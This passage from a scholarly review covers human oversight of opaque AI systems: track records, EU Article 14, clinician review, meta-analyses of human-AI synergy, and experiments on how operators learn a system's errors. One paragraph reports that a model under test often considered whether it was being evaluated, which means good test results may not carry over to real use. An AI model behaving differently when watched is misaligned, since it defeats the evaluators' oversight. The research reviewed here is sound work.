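In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Nathan Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with opaque systems in war or medicine should see themselves as handlers rather than users, much like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler may not know why a dog behaves as it does, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood notes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about the causes of animal behaviour. He concludes that handlers need familiarity more than transparency.

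The analogy is useful mainly for what it implies about training. Wood wants a system's future handlers to be present while engineers train it, so that they see what mistakes it makes and how the engineers correct them. Discussions of military AI often assume instead that soldiers will receive a finished system. Wood also wants handlers to try to trick or break the system, help with repairs after missions, and take responsibility for deciding when not to use it. This would teach them the system's error boundary without requiring them to understand its mechanism. They would also encounter rare failures sooner because they would be looking for them.

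Wood acknowledges that the analogy between dogs and AI systems has several limits. A dog makes a mistake in one place, but a fault in a networked AI system can affect many weapons at once. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system may fail because of bad training data or enemy jamming, so its handler has to watch for different signs. Attachment to a machine can also be dangerous. Wood cites a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, although such robots are meant to spare soldiers the risk.

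Another difference matters more for today's AI. A handler can get to know the same dog over several years, but an update can change a model overnight. And when a company trains one model for millions of people, those people can't all be present during training. Wood's proposal therefore suits a specialised system with a small group of operators better than a general-purpose chatbot. He also gives no experimental evidence that handlers would predict failures better than other operators, and he concedes that familiarity may increase trust without making behaviour easier to predict. Researchers could test whether familiarity helps by asking handlers and newcomers to predict which cases a system will get wrong.

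### What a track record needs

A good track record can replace understanding if the system stays the same, future cases resemble past ones, people can see the outcomes, there are enough cases, and the system behaves in use as it did in tests. Aspirin comes close to meeting all of these conditions, but today's AI models often don't.

Earlier trials of aspirin are evidence about today's tablets because the molecule is the same. Durán and Formanek similarly assume that scientists stop changing a simulation at some point. AI developers often keep changing their models. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list shorter development cycles and changes in performance over time among the main difficulties for human oversight. A hospital may be able to insist on a fixed version and test each update before accepting it. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website usually can't,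 and may be relying on the track record of a model that the company has already replaced.

Even a fixed system can meet unfamiliar cases. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes a program that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's physical environment. Its record at the first hospital was good. Anyone who had known what it was looking at could have predicted the failure, while people who relied on the record had to wait for it to make mistakes elsewhere. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched local doctors' best diagnoses, despite its reported success in the United States. (Disagreement with the doctors doesn't prove that Watson was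 wrong.)

A track record can also mislead when the condition being detected becomes more or less common. About 40 percent of the people in Wu and Zhang's photos had been convicted or were wanted. If the network was right about 95 percent of that group and 95 percent of everyone else, about 93 percent of the people it flagged belonged to that group. In a population where only 1 percent did, the figure would be 16 percent at the same accuracy. Operators of general-purpose models constantly face the problem that a record may not carry over, because they keep using the models for new tasks, and a good record at summarising letters is little evidence that a model can calculate drug doses.

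The people keeping the record also have to find out when the system was wrong. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting doesn't cover problems such as worse performance on particular groups of patients. With language models, how easily users can spot an error depends on the task. A programmer may learn within seconds that code doesn't run, but a lawyer may never learn that a summary left out an important clause unless she reads the whole contract.

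An operator would need about 300 error-free audits to show that a system's error rate is below 1 percent. At five audits each working day, that would take her 12 weeks, and an update may arrive before she finishes. The audits would also establish only an average across all tasks. To show the same thing separately for 20 types of task, she would need about 6,000 audits. Large companies and regulators can collect that many, but most individual operators can't.

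Unlike a drug, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a model it was testing often considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. This doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but people can no longer assume that good test results will carry over to ordinary use. Auditing a random sample of ordinary work is safer, if the model can't tell which outputs the auditors will check.

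A diagnostic program could meet most of these conditions if its version is fixed, it is used on similar patients, and its results are checked against biopsies. A general-purpose model that changes every few weeks meets few of them. These arguments imply that not knowing how a system works should do little harm where its track record is good enough, and more where it isn't. They don't show whether human-machine teams fall short, or whether this ignorance is the cause when they do.

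### What European law asks overseers to understand

The EU's AI Act takes a position between the two sides. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. Overseers must also be able to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

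This passage asks overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, but not how it reaches each output. An opaque system could therefore satisfy it if test results gave overseers a good enough picture of the error boundary. The passage still requires an informed person however good the system's record is, whereas a strict reading of the argument from reliability might not. The Commission's original proposal was more demanding. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) records that it would have required overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system.

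Gaube and colleagues explain that understanding matters because overseers can intervene only if they recognise that something is wrong and have the power to act. Otherwise they bear responsibility for harm that they can't prevent, and the organisation has only an illusion of control. Verifying that overseers understand enough is hard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that such requirements are hard to check with traditional compliance tests. An examiner could show overseers a set of past cases and ask which ones the system got wrong, but Article 14 sets no pass mark.

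The duty does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Designing medical AI to need less oversight

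Like the EU, the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization rely on human overseers, recommending that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that clinicians are poorly prepared for this. In an interview with Michigan Law, he says that they often miss AI errors because they lack time and training, and because they come to defer to a system that is usually right. Often no suitable clinician is available. A clinic without an ophthalmologist gains little from a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

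For now, Price wants hospitals to decide what they expect the clinician to do, because explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking whether it is correct. In the longer term, he wants developers and regulators to evaluate medical AI as a tool that works with little clinical supervision. According to the Regulatory Review, he proposes that the Food and Drug Administration test systems under those conditions and that experts audit random samples once they are in use.

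This would shift the job of judging reliability from individual clinicians to institutions that can collect many more cases. The institutions would still need outcomes they can see and a record that applies to their patients. Establishing whether a record applies could be difficult, since fewer than 5 percent of the AI systems the Food and Drug Administration approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their data. Price also recognises that many small or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff to test systems locally.

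With less oversight, the hospital could also lose the benefit of clinicians on cases they judge better than the system, such as the seven extra surgical scans that the radiologist in the earlier example got right. It could keep that benefit by sending all surgical scans to her and the rest to the system. She would no longer have to decide case by case when to trust the system, but someone at the hospital would still have to know that it does badly on surgical scans.

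## Pooled experiments on joint performance

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined whether people and AI systems fall short when they work together. They used a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, dated from January 2020 to June 2023, that reported how well people and AI performed separately and together. These papers described 106 experiments, many of which tested several conditions, yielding 370 effect sizes.

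To put results from different tasks on a single scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used an effect size called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Compared with the better partner in each experiment, the pairs averaged −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average they showed no synergy. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average pair would score 2.3 points below the better partner. The pairs did show augmentation on average, averaging +0.64 compared with people working alone, or 6.4 points higher on the same test.

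Results varied widely around this average. In 140 of 315 results (44 percent) on decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair did better than either partner alone.

### When pairs fall short

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that went with better or worse results:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Pair against the better partner | Pair against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
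| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | +0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | +0.65 |
| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | +0.59 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | +0.66 |

(When the person is the better partner, the two comparisons are the same. The figures in that row differ slightly because of how the statistical model pools the results.)

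In a decision task, people choose between options or give a number. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives as examples classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do at least as well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then usually had the final say.

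Only three experiments divided the work between the partners in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI learned to classify images and to estimate how people would classify them. It kept the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person and passed the rest to people. People alone classified 67 percent correctly, the AI alone 75 percent and the two together 84 percent. Because the AI used its estimates of people's performance to divide the images, people didn't need to know where it failed. Dividing the work doesn't always help, though. In another of the three, AI-written summaries that people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries that people wrote alone scored 5.8.

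Joint performance depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair usually did better than either partner alone if the person was better, and worse than the AI alone if the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. At recognising birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent.

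Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. But the same pattern could arise if people know nothing about the AI and simply take its advice when they are very unsure of their own answers. That habit improves on the person's own score whether the person or the AI is better at the task. When the person is better, any improvement is synergy, because the pair outperforms both the person and the AI alone. When the AI is better, the person keeps too many of their own answers, and the pair scores below the AI alone. The pooled data can't distinguish between these explanations.

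### What the pooled data say about opacity

The meta-analysis tests whether there is a shortfall but not what causes it. Its closest evidence on opacity compares experiments that gave people information about the AI's output with experiments that didn't. The shortfall was almost the same with or without explanations and smaller with confidence scores, but neither difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention.

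This comparison is weak evidence that opacity is harmless. The experiments with explanations differed from the others in many other ways, and an explanation may not help anyone recognise a wrong answer. Experiments that vary explanations on the same task are a better test.

Experiments with deep learning, the kind of model that is hardest to understand, averaged −0.02 against the better partner, while experiments with simpler kinds of machine learning averaged −0.59. If the difficulty of understanding a model were the main cause of the shortfall, one would expect a larger shortfall with deep learning. But the two groups may have differed in other respects, such as how far the AI outperformed people, so this doesn't show that opacity is harmless.

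The sample also ends in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT was released, so it offers little evidence about people working with today's language models. The shortfall was smaller in later papers. The average was −0.56 for papers from 2020 and +0.11 for those from 2023, although the 2023 figure could easily be due to chance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, extended the work to generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. The average effect size for human-AI pairs was +0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better partner working alone. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20, but it was still significant. Explanations were now associated with greater augmentation,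 and dividing the work was associated with greater synergy.

This update also has weaknesses. Only 54 of its 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and these may not be typical. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Still, the shortfall persisted when the technology changed. If pairs keep falling short wherever the AI is the better partner, they will fall short on more tasks as AI improves.

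### Whether people had a chance to learn

An operator can learn where a system fails only if she finds out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did not give people that chance. In a re-analysis that first appeared in December 2025, they found that the typical experiment in the same 74 papers lasted one session, had no practice trials and gave people about 30 cases without telling them the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included outcome feedback, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed during the experiment.

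The neglect extends beyond this sample. Berger and colleagues cite a survey in which 6 of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions gave outcome feedback. Wang and Baiocchi show that learning can also distort a common type of trial, in which researchers randomly show or hide the algorithm's advice for each case. What people learn from the advice can affect how they handle the cases without it, so researchers can't rely on those cases to measure how people would do if they had never used the algorithm.

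Berger and colleagues found that pairs averaged 0.12 above the better partner with feedback and 0.17 below without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from −0.01 to 0.69. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't, which is weak evidence that it does.

The difference between pairs with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs with explanations and feedback averaged +0.30, while those with explanations alone averaged −0.31. The estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, and the data were 21 times as likely if feedback matters in these conditions than if it doesn't. Without explanations, there was no sign that feedback mattered. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can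 check them against outcomes.

That conclusion rests on very little data. The +0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Only four of the ten papers with feedback tested explanations. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed one of the four, a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which 1,621 people classified reviews or answered logic questions. Human-AI pairs did better overall than either partner alone, but almost entirely because people followed the AI when it was right. On every question that the AI got wrong, people did worse with it than without it, which suggests that feedback and explanations had not taught them to recognise its mistakes.

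The re-analysis is the closest the pooled evidence comes to testing whether ignorance causes the shortfall, but it does not settle the question. None of the experiments varied whether people received feedback, so the ones that gave it may have produced better results for other reasons. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other feature of the experiments, and the direction of the results did not change, but they still describe the results as correlational. Even if feedback caused the improvement, it might have done so by making people better at the task itself. To show that it worked by reducing their ignorance of the system, researchers would also have to measure what people learned about when the system fails.

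Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied whether students received feedback. The students discussed reasoning questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a record of being right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one with a record of being wrong 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the model that had been right and 48 percent for the one that had been wrong, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two.

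This is evidence that not knowing a system's record causes people to rely on it badly. But Jones and colleagues didn't compare joint performance with that of the better partner alone. Students also only had to learn whether a model was generally helpful, which is much easier than learning which cases a mostly accurate model gets wrong.

### Where information gets lost in conversation

The experiments discussed so far mostly gave the AI the whole problem, but a person who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem first. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers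 then asked 1,298 people in the UK what they would do in these scenarios and which conditions they suspected. Each person was randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right response about as often and named a relevant condition more often. The models therefore failed to help people even by the easier standard of augmentation, although the control group could use the internet, so it was not working entirely alone.

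The models named a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, so roughly 26 percentage points had already been lost at that stage. The transcripts suggest that this happened partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also misunderstood some messages.

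At least another 34 points disappeared between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, and 38.7 percent of these were correct. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. This simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, so some of the loss may come from having to describe a case in conversation, whether a person or a model does it. But the human participants did much worse than the simulated patient.

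The study shows a shortfall but does not test whether opacity caused it, because the researchers didn't vary what people knew about the models. Part of the problem was that the models lacked information the patients had. A doctor would have asked more questions. Opacity may have contributed, because someone who doesn't know how a model reaches its advice may not know which symptoms to mention. Bean and colleagues also note that the models' sensitivity to wording makes it hard to form a mental model of them. For example, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's output advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

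Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Today's models are much more capable and may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical tests don't show that they do. In the study, such scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models.

Conversation with a model can also produce synergy. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. People alone got 55.5 percent right, and GPT-4o alone got 71 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 points, so they did better than the model alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39 percent right alone, raised their scores by about 16 points. People also improved on questions the AI could not solve.

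Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate how far each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with the AI but not reliably better alone. This fits the idea that an accurate mental model helps. However, the ratings came from the messages, and people who write good messages may simply get better answers. Riedl and Weidmann say they can't establish a causal effect.

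### Which yardstick to use

Across the 370 results in the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone but better than the person alone. Which comparison matters depends on the options available. A website that could let the AI check hotel reviews by itself would reduce accuracy from 73 to 69 percent by adding people, but one that has to leave the decision to people would raise accuracy from 55 to 69 percent by giving them the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the comparison with the better partner because most people who discuss the potential of human-AI teams assume that the team will outperform either partner. They accept the comparison with the person alone where full automation is illegal, unethical or unsafe. They add that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even when average accuracy falls.

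The evidence for augmentation is somewhat less secure. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results. Neither meta-analysis found clear signs of this in the comparison with the better partner.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to using synergy alone as a standard. They think it lacks a clear theoretical basis. It is also purely relative, so two very inaccurate partners can achieve it by being slightly less inaccurate together. It ignores how large the gain is and how much time and effort it takes. Nobody can measure it until the right answers are known, so an operator can't use it to decide whom to rely on in the case in front of her. They would treat a history of synergy as one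 sign among several that a team is reliable, much as Durán and Formanek treat a simulation's past success.

The −0.23 compares pairs with the better partner working alone, which was sometimes the person and sometimes the AI. The researchers identified the better partner from the results. Compared with the AI alone, pairs averaged +0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so a manager who had replaced every pair with the AI would probably not have done better on average. To gain from splitting up the pairs, the manager would have had to know in advance which partner was better at each task.

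Neither yardstick measures what a pair could have achieved if the operator had known where the system fails. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, pairs showed synergy by doing better than either partner alone, but Riedl and Weidmann calculate that the pairs achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain they would have made by always choosing whichever partner was right. Even a well-informed operator couldn't choose perfectly, so some of the remaining gain was out of reach.

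## Experiments on what operators believe about a system's errors

Researchers can test whether a team suffers when the operator doesn't know where a system fails by keeping the system's accuracy the same and making its failures easier or harder to learn. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a computer game about an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object as defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right.

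The game assigned defects at random, so players couldn't learn to spot them. They could earn a high score only by learning Marvin's error boundary from the feedback after each choice. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and only on small circles. One player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. She then lost more on small blue circles and made several more mistakes before working out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds.

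Her early mental model covered only some of Marvin's failures, so she relied on Marvin too much. A player who concluded that Marvin failed on all small objects would have rejected good recommendations instead. The same lack of knowledge can therefore cause overreliance or underreliance, depending on what the operator assumes.

Players scored higher when a single combination of features described Marvin's failures (red squares, say) than when it took two (red squares and small circles). Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues then made the rule less reliable. When Marvin failed on only 70 or 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on others, the share of players making the best choice still rose over time. When Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the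 rule and 15 percent of the rest, that share stayed close to half. Players also had less reason to learn the rule in that version, because even a player who knew it would have earned an average of only 1 cent for each recommendation she accepted, compared with 4 cents when the rule was exact.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that teams can perform differently with equally accurate systems. Scores changed when they varied how easily players could learn the system's failures, which supports the claim that ignorance of those failures is harmful. They hired 25 people for each version of the game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have removed people who tried to learn the rule and couldn't. The game is weak evidence about whether real teams fall short, because players could press a button to get the right answer and real operators can't. Little research has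 compared different patterns of AI errors, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026).

### When an update moves the errors

Developers may update a system after people have learned where it fails. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied whether a new version is compatible with what users learned from the old one. They measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

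With Marvin's prices, this can greatly change a player's earnings. Suppose Marvin is right on 80 of 100 objects, and a player who has learned which 20 to compute earns 320 cents. An update then fixes 15 of the 20 old failures but introduces 10 new ones, so Marvin is now right on 85 objects. If the player carries on as before, she accepts 70 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and earns 120 cents. If the update had instead fixed five old failures and added no new ones, Marvin would also be right on 85 objects, but she would still earn 320 cents before she noticed the change and 340 once she had learned about it.

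According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of updates showed that a more accurate but incompatible version can make a team perform worse. The study does not perfectly isolate the effect of ignorance, because an update changes the system as well as making the user's knowledge out of date. But since the new version was more accurate, a fall in team performance is hard to explain except by what people had learned about the old one.

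*Updates in Human-AI Teams* found that the usual training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. It proposes penalising new errors during retraining, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

### Generalising from a few answers

Marvin's users did one task many times, but people who use a language model for many different tasks have to guess how it will do on each from the few answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make these guesses the human generalization function. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) cite that work for the finding that people who have seen an AI do one task often can't predict from that how it will do on another.

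The habit works well enough with people, whose abilities tend to go together. Someone who can translate a contract from Japanese can almost certainly count the letters in a common word. Language models can write in dozens of languages, but some have failed to count letters. Researchers call this uneven pattern the "jagged frontier". A user who sees a model succeed at something difficult may stop checking its work on easy tasks, where it might still fail, while one who sees it fail at something easy may not try it on a difficult task that it could do well.

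Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on eight new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding the expected reward, so someone who thinks the tool has a 60 percent chance of success should bid 30 cents.

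People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The complexity of the diagrams the tool failed on mattered much less. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But participants who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams then expected somewhat less of AI in general. In a follow-up analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

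The average bid can't show whether participants learned where the tool failed. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, which might have left her average unchanged. Anthis and colleagues suggest that uneven abilities did not matter much because both patterns of failure were easy to notice. People readily rely on calculators, whose abilities are nothing like a person's, because they know what calculators can do. If this explanation is right, people don't need a system to fail where a person would, as long as they can learn where it does fail. The experiment varied what participants saw of the tool's failures, but it measured only how much they relied on the tool, not how well they performed with it.

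In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people carry their expectations of an AI from one task to the next. In their experiment, 240 US adults worked with a simulated AI on three tasks of ten questions each, in random order. The AI was right on 30 percent of the grammar questions, 60 percent of the travel-plan questions and 90 percent of the picture questions. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

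Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Some of this link could come from people who gave high estimates throughout. But the order of the tasks was random, and people also tended to start with higher estimates if the AI had just been more accurate on a different task, so their experience of the AI had carried over.

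Biswas and colleagues treat completely resetting expectations between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, since a system's success at one task can be evidence of its ability at another. But carrying expectations over is risky when a system's abilities are as uneven as they were here. Someone who moved from pictures to grammar would tend to expect too much of an AI that got seven in ten grammar questions wrong.

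These expectations affected whether people let the AI answer. With self-confidence held constant, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy was associated with about 21 percent higher odds of letting it answer. Ten points more self-confidence was associated with about 14 percent lower odds, with the accuracy estimate held constant. An operator may therefore reject a system's help because she underestimates the system or overestimates herself, and only the first mistake is related to opacity.

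### How much one error changes

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a pattern they called algorithm aversion. Anthis and colleagues summarise this work as showing that people may give up on a simple algorithm after even a minor mistake, and that they judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser.

The 2026 experiments found weaker reactions. Biswas and colleagues asked participants beforehand how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate of the AI's accuracy, and used the replies to work out how firmly they held that estimate. Participants then changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Suppose someone thinks an AI is right 70 percent of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. One error should lower her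 estimate to 63 percent, but if she adjusts only half as much as she should, it falls to 66.5 percent.

Bids for the diagram tool also changed less than one might expect. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, each chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents, not by the full 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may explain why they bid so little, but such doubts explain less well why bids after one failure and after five were so similar.

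A single error can still end someone's use of a system. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a quiz tournament in which an AI player interrupted a question that began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. It answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's human teammates immediately muted it for the rest of the game.

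This is compatible with people changing their estimates too slowly. A player either mutes an AI or leaves it on, so if she was already close to muting it, a small drop in her estimate is enough to make her do it. Some errors are also more informative than others. An answer as far off as Willy Wonka suggests that the AI has completely misunderstood the question, and its high confidence suggests that its confidence doesn't reliably fall when this happens, so a player who reacts strongly to such an answer may be reasoning well.

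### Rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones

Gor and colleagues' tournament shows how skilled people behave when they can choose between AIs and watch them perform. In it, 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. The players knew the agents only by nicknames and chose new agents before each round. On some questions, an AI could answer on its own, and a wrong answer shut its whole team out of the question. Players could prevent this only by muting the AI before they heard the question. On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

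On this second kind of question, the players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. Following one of their two AIs at random would have got 59.4 percent right, and even someone who always knew which one to follow would have got only 77.6 percent. This is clear synergy, but the conditions favoured it, because the question writers had looked for questions on which people and AIs had different weaknesses. The first answers also earned no points, so they may understate what the players could have done alone.

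Underreliance was somewhat more common than overreliance. Players failed to adopt an AI's correct answer 3.9 percent of the time when they were wrong, and switched to an AI's wrong answer 1.7 percent of the time when they were right. They treated agreement as a sign that an answer was correct, which usually helped them. But if one AI agreed with their own wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. If both AIs gave the same wrong answer, players abandoned their own correct answer more than 10 percent of the time. Opacity may have made agreement harder to judge. Several AIs used the same commercial language models, and players who knew the AIs only by nickname couldn't tell whether two of them had reached an answer independently.

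Gor and colleagues estimate that muting the AIs raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Teams captured 79 percent of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them, but they muted an AI at the best moment only 9 percent of the time. They were too late in 73 percent of cases and too early in 18 percent. When they were early, it was by almost ten questions on average, so they lost the AI's help for half the game.

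Players seemed to learn as the tournament went on. When their two AIs disagreed and one was right, they picked the right one 27.1 percent of the time at first and 75 percent by the end. Some of this improvement may have come from the format, because only winners advanced through the knockout rounds at the end.

Underreliance also appears among doctors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw information about the case that the AI lacked. The extra information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and double-counted evidence by treating the predictions as independent of their own information. The researchers did not test whether the radiologists would have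 used the predictions better if they had known more about the system.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too weakly to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. Telling such people more about the AI would therefore leave most of their underreliance in place. Participants also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, so the same person may give the AI too little weight and still let it replace some of her own work.

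### Changing what people know

Gor and colleagues observed how players used AIs but didn't vary what the players knew about them, so their results can't show that knowing its AI better makes a team do better. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* has the same limitation. People who won more often in that study had better estimates of what the AI could do, but winning may have given them more chances to see its abilities. Researchers did plant failures in the AI helpers in the strategy game, but the participants who understood the planted rules had worked them out for themselves and may have been better players anyway.

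Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, varied what people knew about how a system works. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools to write a cover letter using a tool that suggested how to continue the text. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for example that a language model produces a list of suggestions and the tool then filters them. The researchers set the tool to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

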